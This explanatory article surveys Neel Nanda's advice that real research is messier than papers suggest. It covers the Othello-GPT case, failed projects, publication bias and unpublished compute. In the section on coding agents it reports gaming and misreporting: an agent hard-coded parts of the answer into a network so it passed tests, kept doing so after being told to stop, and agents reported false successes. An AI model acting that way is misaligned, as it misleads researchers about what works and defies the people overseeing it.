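# Neel Nanda's advice that real research is messier than papers suggest

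## What Nanda tells new researchers

Neel Nanda is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work by examining their internals. When he gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in July 2025, he was 26, ran the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had mentored about 50 junior researchers in four years. He has an undergraduate degree and no doctorate. That year he also wrote at length about how he thinks people should do research. In much of it, he tells beginners that confusion, dead ends and failed hypotheses are normal and don't mean they lack ability.

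Nanda's advice appears in a sequence of four posts from April and May 2025 and in a guide for people who want to become mechanistic interpretability researchers, last updated in September 2025. The first post, *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), sets out the stages of a project. *My Research Process* (2025), published a day later, deals with habits of mind. The third post covers "research taste", his term for the judgement that guides open-ended decisions, and the fourth, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), covers writing machine learning (ML) papers. The guide is more prescriptive than the posts and contains most of his numbers. He offers all of this advice as opinion, drawn from supervising more than 20 papers, and warns that it may not work for other people.

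### The stages of a project

Nanda divides a project into four stages, each with a single aim. During ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. Nanda considers this the slowest skill to learn because months can pass before anyone knows whether an idea was good, so he advises beginners to take a problem from a mentor or to replicate and extend a published result.

In the next stage, exploration, the researcher has a topic but no firm hypothesis and aims to gain information. One of Nanda's example starting points is what changes inside a language model when developers fine-tune it for chat. That question is too vague to test, so the researcher runs many small experiments, plots the results in different ways, reads what the model writes and keeps a running document of anything striking. In the guide, he suggests making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are quick enough. Most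 of the work at this stage is often working out which question to ask, and he thinks turning a good question into a precise hypothesis is often easy after that.

The understanding stage begins once the researcher has hypotheses specific enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would count for or against them. The chat question might now be whether the model stores a summary of the user's prompt at the special marker that closes the user's turn. The researcher tries to convince themselves that it does or doesn't. Once they are fairly convinced, they start distillation, which means reducing the findings to a few claims and backing them with stronger evidence than they needed to persuade themselves, enough to persuade a sceptical outsider.

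Projects often move back and forth between these stages. While testing a hypothesis, researchers often find that they posed it badly or that an experiment made no sense, and they return to exploration for a while. Writing up also exposes gaps, and Nanda says it is common not to really understand a project until one has written about it. Some people discover only then that the project is far messier than they thought, and have to go back a stage or two. He calls this "totally fine and normal", a phrase he uses in the first post for each of the three stages after ideation.

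Nanda's scheme matters for beginners mainly because they often misjudge which stage they are in. Junior researchers often get stuck early in a project and do not know what to do next, and he thinks this is because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. Researchers who are exploring often lack the clear goal and obvious next experiment that they should have when testing a hypothesis, and juniors who hold exploratory work to that standard feel bad about having no plan. He suggests building a stock of routine moves that produce information, such as changing the prompt, reading examples from the dataset, or setting a five-minute timer and listing everything one is curious about. He calls feeling stuck "largely a skill issue", by which he means a skill that people can learn.

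In the guide, Nanda says that in his experience researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is happening and what the plan is. He gives no timings to support this, and "often" is vague. But if he is roughly right, a beginner who still has no plan two weeks into a four-week project is fairly typical.

In the first post, Nanda also briefly warns readers about morale, telling them to "Expect frustration, dead ends, and failed hypotheses". He says that feeling like an impostor is common, that readers' standards are probably too high, and that few people are any good at the strategic side of research when they start. He recommends focusing on the process and on what one is learning, and taking breaks, which he thinks usually increase total productive time, but he cites no research for any of these claims.

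### Rules for dead ends

Dead ends are normal in research, and Nanda gives new researchers time limits to help them decide how long to spend on one. The limits for the throwaway mini-projects he sets beginners (one to five days each, for two to four weeks) differ from those for the fuller projects that follow.

| Kind of work | Limit | Nanda's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-project | 2 hours without learning anything | Change approach |
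| Mini-project | 2–3 approaches that were dead ends | Fine to change problem |
| Fuller project | 5 hours without learning something new | Probably change approach |
| Fuller project | 2 days without learning something new | Seriously consider a pivot |
| Fuller project | End of each 1–2 week sprint | Pivot, unless the project looks truly promising |

The hourly and daily limits apply to time spent without learning anything. An experiment that rules out a hypothesis restarts them, but an afternoon of tidy coding doesn't if it teaches the researcher nothing. A project can therefore be worth another day even after several failures.

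The numbers also depend on working in a field where many experiments take minutes. A two-hour limit would mean little to someone waiting a week for a training run. Nanda considers short feedback loops one of the big advantages of mechanistic interpretability over the rest of machine learning, and he hopes his framework will suit other empirical sciences that have them.

Pivoting by default is the most demanding of these rules, because it requires researchers to justify continuing a project. Nanda argues that beginners probably chose their first project badly, and that weeks or months spent on a failed direction are among the largest wastes of time in research. He considers pressing his mentees to pivot one of the most valuable things he does for them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recounts how his own team made a similar change on a larger scale, moving away from the goal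 of reverse-engineering models and towards tasks with measurable results that bear on safety problems in today's systems.

Nanda tells readers of the guide that they need no plan, but immediately adds that this "does not mean you should just screw around". Someone who is exploring still has to prioritise, and should maximise information gained per unit of time. He wants them to stop before any experiment longer than 30 minutes and ask whether something else would teach them as much sooner. On fuller projects, he suggests stepping back every hour or two to check for rabbit holes, and he asks for a post-mortem of at least an hour after each mini-project. He thinks exploration should eventually feel like play, but following one's curiosity requires well-calibrated intuitions, which beginners do not have yet.

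The rules can also harm readers they do not suit. A researcher who abandons every idea at the first difficulty never learns how to get unstuck, and Nanda warns against this too. He acknowledges that different people need different advice, since some get lost in rabbit holes and should move on sooner, while others never start because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity that does not exist. He leaves readers to decide which group they are in and ignore whatever does not apply, because he thinks they probably know. This is in tension with his own view that juniors often cannot tell what stage of a project they are in. A mentor can judge for them, but a beginner working alone has little to go on besides how much time has passed.

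### Why papers come out clean

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda writes that a research project is often "a mess of fun results, confusions, insights, and remaining ..." and rarely feels finished. Readers will take away only a few sentences from a paper, so the researcher distills the project into one to three claims, picks the most convincing experiments for each, and moves the rest to an appendix or drops it. Nanda calls the main body of a paper a "highlights reel".

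Nanda also suggests that researchers go back at the end of a project, if they have time, and run a more decisive experiment, perhaps on more models or with larger samples. By then they have a much better idea of which evidence is most telling. This is good practice, but it makes the research look even tidier. The experiments in a paper may not be the ones that led the researchers to their claim, and a reader can learn very little from the paper about the order in which they found things out.

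Papers leave out much of what a beginner would most like to know. Nanda's examples include the steps it took to get a method to work, the ways experiments went wrong, and the point someone misunderstood for months before getting it right. He finds it "a real shame" that researchers often discard this knowledge, and he likes to see it in a first appendix or an accompanying blog post.

Nanda considers it good writing, not dishonesty, to leave out details that have no bearing on a paper's claims. He distinguishes this from selective reporting, which is publishing the results that worked and leaving out those that did not. Writing to a story makes it very tempting to ignore results that contradict the claims, and he tells authors to look for such results and to discuss the limits of their evidence. Authors can tell which kind of cutting they are doing, but someone who has only the finished paper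 usually cannot.

Nanda thinks a great many papers are bad, which is a second reason to distrust them as a yardstick. He estimates that at least half are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough, though this is his impression and not based on a sample or count. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation for the results which the authors never tested. He is also sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false. He describes a study of a toy model in which he worked out the algorithm he expected the network to use before the key evidence came in. He felt very confident of it, but follow-up work found that the network was doing something else.

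A beginner who compares a confusing week with a smooth paper is comparing everything they did with a selection of what somebody else did, and the paper may also be wrong. In the four posts and the guide, Nanda never tells newcomers not to measure their progress against finished papers. The warning is an inference from his scattered remarks about mess, distillation and high standards, though it looks safe. He comes nearest in the post on research taste, where he calls papers "a biased dataset", citing publication bias, and says that new researchers commonly assume everything in a paper was reasonable or done for principled reasons. But there he is discussing how to learn judgement from papers, and he does not mention how readers judge themselves. In his process record of a project on Othello-GPT (a model trained on moves in the board game Othello), he also wishes that more work showed the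 actual research process and not just a final product.

### Finished work as a credential

In the same guide where he tells beginners to expect confusion, Nanda tells them that public research output is their best credential, whether they want a job, a PhD place or a mentor. In the interview with 80,000 Hours he called a paper "a portable credential", meaning that it counts wherever the author wrote it. He reasons that hiring managers have to make an uncertain bet on little information while every applicant tries to look like the perfect fit, so they need signals that are hard to fake, and the best one is a record of finished projects. This makes the advice to expect confusion awkward for newcomers, because the people who decide on their future will mostly see their work after distillation, with the mess removed.

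Nanda advises beginners to spend their first weeks of research on mini-projects that nobody expects them to write up. When they do write, he thinks the bar is lower than most of them suppose. He says a blog post is fine to begin with, and anyone who learned something cool in a project has enough for a preprint or a workshop paper. For those who need a conference publication, his advice in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* is to do the best science they can for most of the project and package it for reviewers near the end. If the packaging made the work noticeably worse, they can undo it before they post the paper publicly. He thinks peer review is a poor test of truth, and cites an experiment in which the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave some papers to two sets of reviewers. On his reading of the results, an independent committee would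 have rejected half of the papers chosen as spotlights. He also concedes that many of his readers need publications more than he does.

Nanda also says that people wholly new to the field can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months under his supervision at MATS, a full-time mentoring programme. That may encourage applicants, but it is a hard benchmark for someone who has just read that their standards are too high. He also recommends that first-time authors choose projects whose story will be obvious from the outset, such as showing that one method beats the best existing method on some measure. Such projects need much less exploration, so beginners avoid some of the mess he otherwise tells them to get used to.

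Nanda also values negative results, which show that a hypothesis is false or that a method does not work. He says he often thinks well of people who release careful ones and poorly of people who dress up weak positive results, and that he has had only positive feedback for publishing his own. If employers in the field agree with him, a failed project can still earn its author some credit. In his post on writing papers, though, he accepts that many reviewers do not value negative results or failed replications as he does. He also points out there that a project can fail because the idea was wrong or because the researcher was unlucky or incompetent, and that readers cannot tell which without some evidence of competence. This is hardest on beginners, because an established researcher's negative result is more informative than a stranger's. A newcomer can narrow the gap with strong baselines,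 checks for bugs and shared code, but that is much more work than a throwaway project usually gets.

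## First-hand records of how projects went

In 2023 Nanda spent about 20 hours over two and a half days studying Othello-GPT, then published a long account of what he did and in what order. The model is a small network that learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves alone, yet it tracks the state of the board internally. Nanda found that it represents each disc as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white, and that a linear probe (a very simple classifier that reads a fact off a model's activations) can recover the board in those terms.

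Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2022) had already recovered the board from the model's activations in *Emergent World Representations*, but only with a non-linear probe. Their linear probes did poorly. This bothered Nanda, because he thought that models generally store what they compute in a form that linear probes can read, and he would have become notably more pessimistic about his field if that were wrong. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted a hidden linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the original team, expected a truly non-linear one, as Nanda recounts in his first write-up of the result, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*.

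### Twenty hours on Othello-GPT

Nanda began by learning the game, which he had never played, and building tools to plot it, but then he had no clear next step. His main idea was to take apart one of the earlier team's non-linear probes, but that seemed like a pain, so he instead measured how much each layer of the model contributed to its choice of move. From this he learned roughly which layers mattered. He tried plotting attention patterns, which show the earlier moves that the model draws on at each step, and got nowhere. He didn't notice his first clue to the answer, which was that some attention heads, the components that produce these patterns, drew only on every second move.

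He next tried activation patching, which involves running a model on two nearly identical inputs, copying some of the activations from one run into the other, and seeing how far the output changes to match. Nanda wanted two games with similar boards that differed in a few key places, but every sequence of moves had to be legal, and changing an early move affects everything after it. He settled for something cruder, taking the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changing only the last one, which turned one square from a legal next move into an illegal one.

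He again saw nothing useful in the attention patterns, though in hindsight he can see alternating bands in the plot. Comparing neurons between the two games worked better and narrowed the search to about ten. He then got sidetracked looking at neurons in general with no particular goal, lost momentum and went back to patching. When he copied single neurons from the original game into the altered one, one restored 75% of the effect.

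Nanda dropped what he was doing to work out what this neuron responded to. He took the 30 positions that activated it most, out of only 50 games, and averaged the boards. He also tried flipping the colours on alternate moves, so that the average compared the current player's discs with the opponent's. This made it clear that the neuron responded to one player's disc on a certain square and the other player's disc on the square diagonally next to it. He can't recall exactly how he thought of flipping the colours, but he thinks it came partly from seeing that the neuron fired on alternate moves within a game, but on odd moves in some games and even moves in others.

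Soon afterwards, he had just decided to investigate a different neuron in depth when he wrote "Omg idea!" in his notes and guessed why linear probes had failed. His instinct was to check more neurons first, but he was late for work, so he went straight to training a probe, which he had never done before. He guessed the settings, picked a layer that seemed late enough, and trained separate probes for odd and even moves, and these worked on the first long run.

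Let *s* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The model stores the product *m* = *s* × *t*, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". On black's turns *m* equals *s*, and on white's turns it equals −*s*, so a linear probe trained to detect black discs across a whole game meets two opposite patterns that cancel out. A linear probe does work within one player's turns, because *t* is then constant. A non-linear probe can combine *m* with *t* to recover the colour, and Nanda suspects that the original one had learned to do this.

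### The same project as a paper

Later that year the work became a conventional paper, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The table compares the order of events in the process record with the paper's main text.

| In the process record | In the paper |
|---|---|
| Alternating attention heads, seen early and not noticed | A finding, reported after the main result |
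| Patching with one altered move | Left out |
| The neuron that restored 75% of the effect | Left out |
| "Mine" and "theirs", reached near the end | The "key insight" of the introduction |
| Quick probes at one layer, for odd and even moves | A probe for every layer, compared with four baselines |
| A few trial edits to the model's board | 1,000 test cases for each kind of edit |

The paper is much better evidence for the claim. In it, Nanda and colleagues report that linear probes for black and white never got above 75% accuracy, while those for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6%. They also changed the colour of a disc in the model's internal board and counted the model's wrong predictions about which moves were now legal. Their simple edit left an average of 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 with no edit and 0.12 with the original team's more elaborate method. Nanda had called his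 own trial edits the weakest part of his investigation. His co-author Andrew Lee ran every experiment in the paper, so it includes none of the experiments that led Nanda to the idea.

The paper includes a surprising result that it doesn't fully explain. Late in a game, the model often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the state of the board, and the paper offers some guesses about why. It leaves out the search that led to its findings, but nothing omitted weakens the claim, so this is the kind of omission that Nanda defends as good writing.

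A process record is tidied too. Nanda calls his "somewhat stylised", and it differs slightly from his first write-up. In that write-up, he noticed that some neurons fired on alternate moves, then investigated further and found the important one. In the process record, patching led him to that neuron first, and he noticed the alternation while studying it. The discrepancy is small, but it concerns the step where he had the idea, which he says he cannot fully remember.

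Nanda thinks he was pretty lucky that the project was so fruitful. He also had years of relevant practice and was using a software library he had written himself, and he says he has no idea whether working this fast is good advice for newcomers. He estimates that he spent about four of the 20 hours on plotting tools and could have managed with much less. He doesn't divide up the rest, so the record can't confirm his later estimate that researchers often spend over half of a project working out what is going on. The record is consistent with that estimate, though, since he had no firm hypothesis until close to the end. The broader finding has held up. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all seven learned the board's layout.

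### Projects that stopped

Accounts of failed projects are harder to find. Boris the Brave (2025), in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, described three from a sabbatical he was using to learn the field. The first followed up a paper which found that language models add numbers using something like trigonometry. He wondered whether they multiply by taking logarithms and adding them in this way. He found a direction in the model's activations that tracked the logarithm of a number, but when he disrupted it he saw no significant effect on the model's answers, and he found no sign of the trigonometric part. On reflection, he thinks models probably don't multiply the way they add.

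The second project was about how models memorise facts, a topic Nanda had told him was "cursed". He trained a toy model to memorise random true-or-false facts and found that it could store about two bits per parameter. He later learned that this was already a standard result, and decided it was too small to write up fully. In the third project, he tested a new tool for finding features inside models that needed less compute, and improved one measure of its accuracy by 10%. But he couldn't convince himself that the features were good enough to justify more time, and he was busy with several other things.

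Only the first of these is strictly a negative result, and even that one is tentative. He dropped the second because other people already knew the answer, and the third because he judged his time better spent elsewhere. The reasons he gives have little to do with ability, though a beginner might blame all three on a lack of it.

One commenter on the post objected to the word "failed", because each project had code and a write-up, which is further than most failed projects get. The commenter was more curious about projects that had "died" earlier. The commenter also looks for embarrassing admissions in posts like this, such as an obvious blunder, and didn't really find any. Boris the Brave had said at the outset that he was including only projects with something still worth reporting. He called the projects in his next round-up "minor" instead, because readers had complained that he called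 negative, trivial or inconclusive results failures. By then he was on a mentoring programme, and he described short side projects as relief from the often frustrating work of "Actual Research". The round-up covers only those side projects because he wasn't ready to write about his main one.

The Othello project is a clear example of good work that involved wandering, but first-hand accounts can't show how often this happens. The people who write them have usually succeeded at something and are willing to look foolish in public. Researchers who wandered for a year and left the field mostly don't post about it, and neither do those whose projects went roughly to plan.

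The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a sabbatical year at Stanford in the early 1990s watching scientists run experiments and argue in lab meetings, according to The Transmitter's *In memoriam Kevin Dunbar*. Over six years he analysed scientists' conversations at leading North American universities, and Times Higher Education reports that more than half of the experiments discussed in his recordings had produced unexpected results. This supports Nanda's general picture without depending on anyone's memory. But an unexpected result isn't necessarily a dead end, and scientists may well spend more of their meetings on surprises than on experiments that went as expected.

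### Other researchers on being lost

Several scientists gave advice like Nanda's before he did, and they disagree with him mainly about what to do next. Martin Schwartz's *The importance of stupidity in scientific research* (2008) begins with a friend who left her PhD because it made her feel stupid every day. Schwartz, a cell biologist, had felt the same and got used to it. As a student, he took a problem to Henry Taube, a chemist who won the Nobel Prize two years later, and Taube didn't know how to solve it. Schwartz realised that nobody did, which was why it was a research problem, and then solved it in a couple of days by trying a few things.

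Schwartz separates this "absolute stupidity", which comes from working on something nobody understands, from the relative kind, where other students have done the reading and you haven't. He also sets aside bright people whose field doesn't suit their talents. The distinction is useful, but students who feel stupid can't easily tell which kind it is, and the essay offers no test. Nanda treats being stuck as a problem of skill, to work on with routine moves and time limits, whereas Schwartz wants students to become comfortable with the feeling. Schwartz thinks getting things wrong repeatedly is fine as long as one learns something each time, and Nanda agrees with that condition. The essay's publisher said in 2020, introducing an excerpt headed *Why is stupidity in scientific research important?*, that the essay had reached over a million people.

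In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), Uri Alon, a biologist at the Weizmann Institute, writes that papers take the shortest path from a question, A, to an answer, B. In most real projects, the researcher sets out for B, but experiments stop working and the basic assumptions seem wrong. Alon calls this period "the cloud". With luck, the researcher notices a different problem, C, in the material at hand and pursues it instead. In a later talk, *Why truly innovative science demands a leap into the unknown*, Alon adds that the researcher then publishes a paper that goes straight from A to C. He went through the cloud twice during his PhD, and the first time he couldn't get out of bed in the morning. When he asked other graduate students, they told him that the same thing had happened to them and nobody had warned them.

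Alon's remedy is support from a mentor, and he sets no deadline for leaving the cloud. In the talk he describes his group being stuck for a year on the networks of interactions inside cells, until they printed one on a huge sheet of paper and saw that it was made up of a few repeating patterns. He considers that their most important discovery. Under Nanda's limits, they would have been considering a pivot within days. But Alon also says that people can stay in the cloud for a whole career, and a group that spent a year there and found nothing would probably not give a talk about it.

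The two also disagree about how to begin. Alon forbids new members of his lab to commit to a problem in their first three months, because a typical project takes years and a week spent choosing can save months. Nanda starts beginners on throwaway projects of a few days. Both rules are probably sensible in their own fields, since a wrong choice wastes far more time when each experiment is slow.

*Lessons from My First 8 Years of Research*, by the AI researcher Tom Silver, is closer to Nanda's advice. Silver wrote the first part in 2018 and added to it in 2024, after finishing his PhD. He regrets staying too long in several early dead ends, and blames his reluctance to abandon work he had already put time into. When he rules out an idea, he now writes down why, which gives him something to show for the day and keeps him from wasting time on the same idea later. He says that the ups and downs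 never go away, but that after a few rounds he stopped taking them as a sign that something was wrong.

### Putting the likely failure first

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt focuses on when failures happen in a project. He used to do the easy parts first, then reach the hard part, find a fundamental obstacle and have to scrap the whole plan, including the finished parts. He instead recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time, usually the parts that are quick and likely to fail. He says he made little progress for over a year before working this way and then finished a project every four months on average, though he credits other changes too.

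This example uses invented numbers. A project has two parts, A and B, and is worthless unless both work. A takes 10 days and has a 90% chance of working. B takes 2 days and has a 30% chance. The researcher finds out whether a part works only after finishing it, and stops if it doesn't.

- Trying B first costs 2 days, plus 10 more in the 30% of cases where B works: 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 days on average.
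- Trying A first costs 10 days, plus 2 more in the 90% of cases where A works: 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 days on average.

The chance of success is 27% in either order (0.9 × 0.3), so someone who kept trying projects like this would fail equally often either way. But they would need about 18.5 days per success with B first and about 44 with A first, a difference that counting dead ends would not reveal.

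For projects with many parts, Steinhardt suggests ranking the parts by failure rate. If a part takes *T* days, works with probability *p*, and its failure is equally likely to show up at any moment, the rate is −ln(*p*)/*T*. The rate is about 0.60 per day for B and 0.01 for A, so B goes first. Steinhardt admits that nobody can estimate these numbers well, and he sorts tasks only into rough bands. He also looks for quick early checks, such as downloading a few thousand examples before building a whole dataset.

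All this assumes that the researcher can list the parts. Nanda's exploration stage is for people who can't yet, although he too tells them to maximise information per unit of time. Steinhardt is stricter about quitting. He thinks losing enthusiasm after a few failed attempts doesn't rule an idea out, and one failed experiment may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to implement it. He wants to know why it failed, because he once spent months on different approaches that all failed for the same reason. Nanda's default of pivoting at the end of a sprint would let a researcher drop an idea without learning why it failed.

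### When first answers become cheap

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves, have made it easier to try an idea. In a February post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, who said that a first answer to a research question now comes back "basically for free, in terms of human effort". Papailiopoulos used to put together something clumsy himself or ask a student to run a short test. Now he needs only the agent Claude Code and a few days of computing time. He added that he doesn't know what this means for research in the long run.

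In *Can You Train a Computer?*, Papailiopoulos describes returning to a project he had abandoned. He had asked a student to train a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to execute programs in a language with a single instruction. It didn't work, and they dropped it within a couple of weeks, blaming the huge number of possible programs. In 2026 he gave the problem to two coding agents. With his guidance, one of them trained a small network that ran over 99.5% of its test programs correctly, including kinds that weren't in its training data. He had come to think the original obstacle was mostly tedium. As Steinhardt would have warned, the earlier failure was weak evidence about whether the idea was sound.

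The agents also produced false successes. Ordinary training failed for both at first, and one then wrote parts of the answer into the network's code by hand, which let it pass the tests. It listed its shortcuts when Papailiopoulos asked, but it didn't stop when he told it to. He had to keep checking the other agent as well, and he came up with arguably the most important idea himself, which was to give the network a much smaller vocabulary.

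In the earlier illustration, if an agent cuts the researcher's time on B from 2 days to a quarter of a day and its reports are reliable, the average time for the project falls from 5 days to 3.25. But if the agent reports a success half the time when B has failed, the researcher goes on to A in 65% of cases instead of 30%, and the average rises to 6.75 days, longer than without the agent. Papailiopoulos was well placed to catch the shortcuts because he and his colleagues had built a network of this kind by hand three years earlier. A beginner would probably have missed some of them.

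## What published papers leave out

Complaints that papers misdescribe research are much older than machine learning. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud? (1963)*, a BBC talk, the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Peter Medawar answered yes. He meant that papers misrepresent the thinking that led to the work, not that they get the facts wrong.

In a standard biology paper of the time, the results section listed facts without comment, and the authors waited until the discussion to interpret them. Medawar thought this forced scientists to pretend they had started with no ideas about what they would find. He traced the format to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that general truths grow out of simple observation. Medawar replied that nobody observes without expectations, and that observations can't prove a generalisation that contains more information than they do. Following the philosopher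 Karl Popper, he argued that scientists start with a guess, which determines which experiments they run and which observations they treat as relevant. They use logic later, to test the guess.

Medawar wanted authors to put the discussion first, so that readers would meet the hypothesis before the facts. Machine-learning papers mostly do something like this already, as the Othello-GPT paper does with its "key insight", but they still leave out how the researchers arrived at the idea. Medawar's claim that all experimental work starts from some expectation also fits poorly with Nanda's exploration stage, unless a vague hunch counts as an expectation. He offered no measurements, calling his argument a hypothesis and leaving the evidence to later speakers. In *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, Howitt and Wilson (2014) applied the argument to teaching and warned that undergraduates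 who learn from textbooks and papers could get a misleading picture of research.

Even if every paper told the full story of its own project, readers could get a misleading picture because they see only some of the projects. For example, if ten people try five ideas each and publish only the ten ideas that work, readers see ten successes and no failures, though only one idea in five worked. If each idea has an independent 20% chance of working, each person has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five times. On average, about three of the ten people would have nothing to publish, and they might be no less able than the rest.

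### Counting unpublished studies

Real selection is less complete than this, and it is hard to measure because most unpublished work leaves no trace. Registered reports give researchers one way to estimate it. For these, a journal reviews the question and methods before the results exist, and agrees to publish whatever the study finds if the researchers follow their plan. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared the 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

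A 96% rate of positive results is hard to believe. Suppose a share *p* of the hypotheses are true, and a study detects a true effect with probability *w* (its statistical power) and finds an effect 5% of the time when there is none. The expected share of positive results is then *pw* + 0.05(1 − *p*). Even if every hypothesis were true, a 96% rate would require 96% power, and Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology* that the field is notorious for low power. A 44% rate is much easier to explain. For example, it would result from 80% power if a little over half of the hypotheses were true.

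But researchers chose which format to use. They may have picked registered reports to test unlikely hypotheses or to recheck findings they doubted, and either would lower the share of positive results. Scheel and colleagues call a reduction in bias "a plausible factor" and don't claim it explains the whole difference.

In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) worked from a complete list of 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012 by TESS, a US programme. TESS runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. It requires samples large enough to detect an effect, so a null result, meaning one that doesn't support the hypothesis, is hard to blame on a small or careless study. Franco and colleagues found out what had happened to 221 of the experiments, partly by emailing the researchers behind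 more than 100 that had left no trace online.

About 41% of these experiments gave strong support to their hypotheses, 37% gave mixed results and 22% gave null results. Researchers published roughly 60% of the strong results, half of the mixed ones and only 20% of the null ones. Null results therefore made up about 9% of the published studies, compared with 22% of all studies. This is a serious distortion, though much milder than in the illustration. Most of the experiments at least partly worked, but the figures exclude whatever the researchers tried and dropped before they had developed an idea far enough to win a competitive grant.

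Most of the selection happened before any journal saw the work. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Franco and colleagues found no significant link between a study's result and whether it got published among the studies that were written up, although that comparison includes only about 17 null results. Franco and colleagues classified 26 emails from researchers explaining why they had written no paper. Fifteen researchers thought a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting, and nine had prioritized other projects. The remaining two had eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

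### The runs behind a published model

In machine learning, several groups have measured the computing behind a finished model. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) examined the logs from Strubell's earlier work on a language-analysis model, which had led to a prize-winning paper at a leading conference in 2018. The project ran 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. They lasted from three minutes, which indicated a crash, to nine days. In total, they used about 27 years of graphics processor (GPU) time, equivalent to roughly 60 GPUs running constantly for six months. Renting the computing to train one such model would have cost at most $175, compared with $103,000 to $350,000 for the whole project.

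The 4,789 jobs came from 123 planned searches for good settings, so a discarded job wasn't necessarily a failure. In a grid search, the researcher trains a model with every combination of a few settings and keeps the best. Trying six learning rates with six network sizes takes 36 runs, and the researcher discards 35 of them even if everything goes to plan. Some of the jobs certainly failed, but the total doesn't show how many.

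Newer figures cover much larger projects. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports the energy used to build OLMo, a family of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The 813 development runs used 459 megawatt-hours, compared with 913 for the final training runs. For the later Olmo 3 models, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million total GPU-hours, excluding the computing used to generate training data.

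Outsiders have to estimate what companies spend on computing. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared that estimate with the spending that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public.

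| Developer | Measure | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo models, 2025 paper | Energy | 67% | 33% |
| Olmo 3, 2026 paper | GPU-hours | 18% | 82% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | Spending | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Spending | 12.3% | 87.7% |

The OpenAI figure is the least certain because it relies on documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and on Epoch AI's guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. Without the $1 billion that this guess adds, final runs would still account for only about 12%. For all three companies, "everything else" includes basic research and generating synthetic training data as well as trial and error.

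Development's share of computing at Olmo rose more than the 2026 paper suggests. That paper gives the earlier share as about 50% of the total, but in the 2025 figures development used half as much energy as the final runs, or a third of the total. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to a longer training process, because each added stage needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the computing for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, and over 90% at every later stage.

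None of these sources separates failed runs from the rest. Olmo's development included failures, but also tuning, trials of different data mixtures, and ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see how much it mattered. The figures measure work that readers of a paper don't see, but a researcher could do a great deal of that work without being confused. They also miss most of the confusion Nanda describes, because someone who spends a week studying plots and wondering what to ask next uses almost no computing power.

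### Leaving out the route or the contrary results

To apply Nanda's distinction between tidying a paper and selective reporting, a researcher can ask whether the missing material would change a sceptical reader's mind about the claim. Contrary results would, so it is misleading to omit them, but researchers can save readers time by leaving out abandoned approaches and settings that performed worse, since these usually wouldn't affect the reader's view of the claim.

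The two TESS researchers who later published positive findings may have failed this test. If their papers didn't mention the earlier null results, readers missed the better evidence, since the null results came from larger and more representative samples. A beginner who reads such a paper gets a false idea of both the subject and how research goes.

Leaving out tuning runs can be harmless or misleading. Suppose a new method is no better than an old one, and scores for both vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher who runs the old method once and the new one ten times, then reports the new method's best score, will on average show an improvement of about 1.5 points. The reported scores are real, but the nine omitted runs are evidence against the claimed improvement. Strubell and colleagues asked authors to report their tuning time partly because it could show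 when they had tuned their own method more than the one they compared it with.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI in October, describes an experiment in which AI agents did something very similar. Owen and Bye gave agents running on two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a human technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

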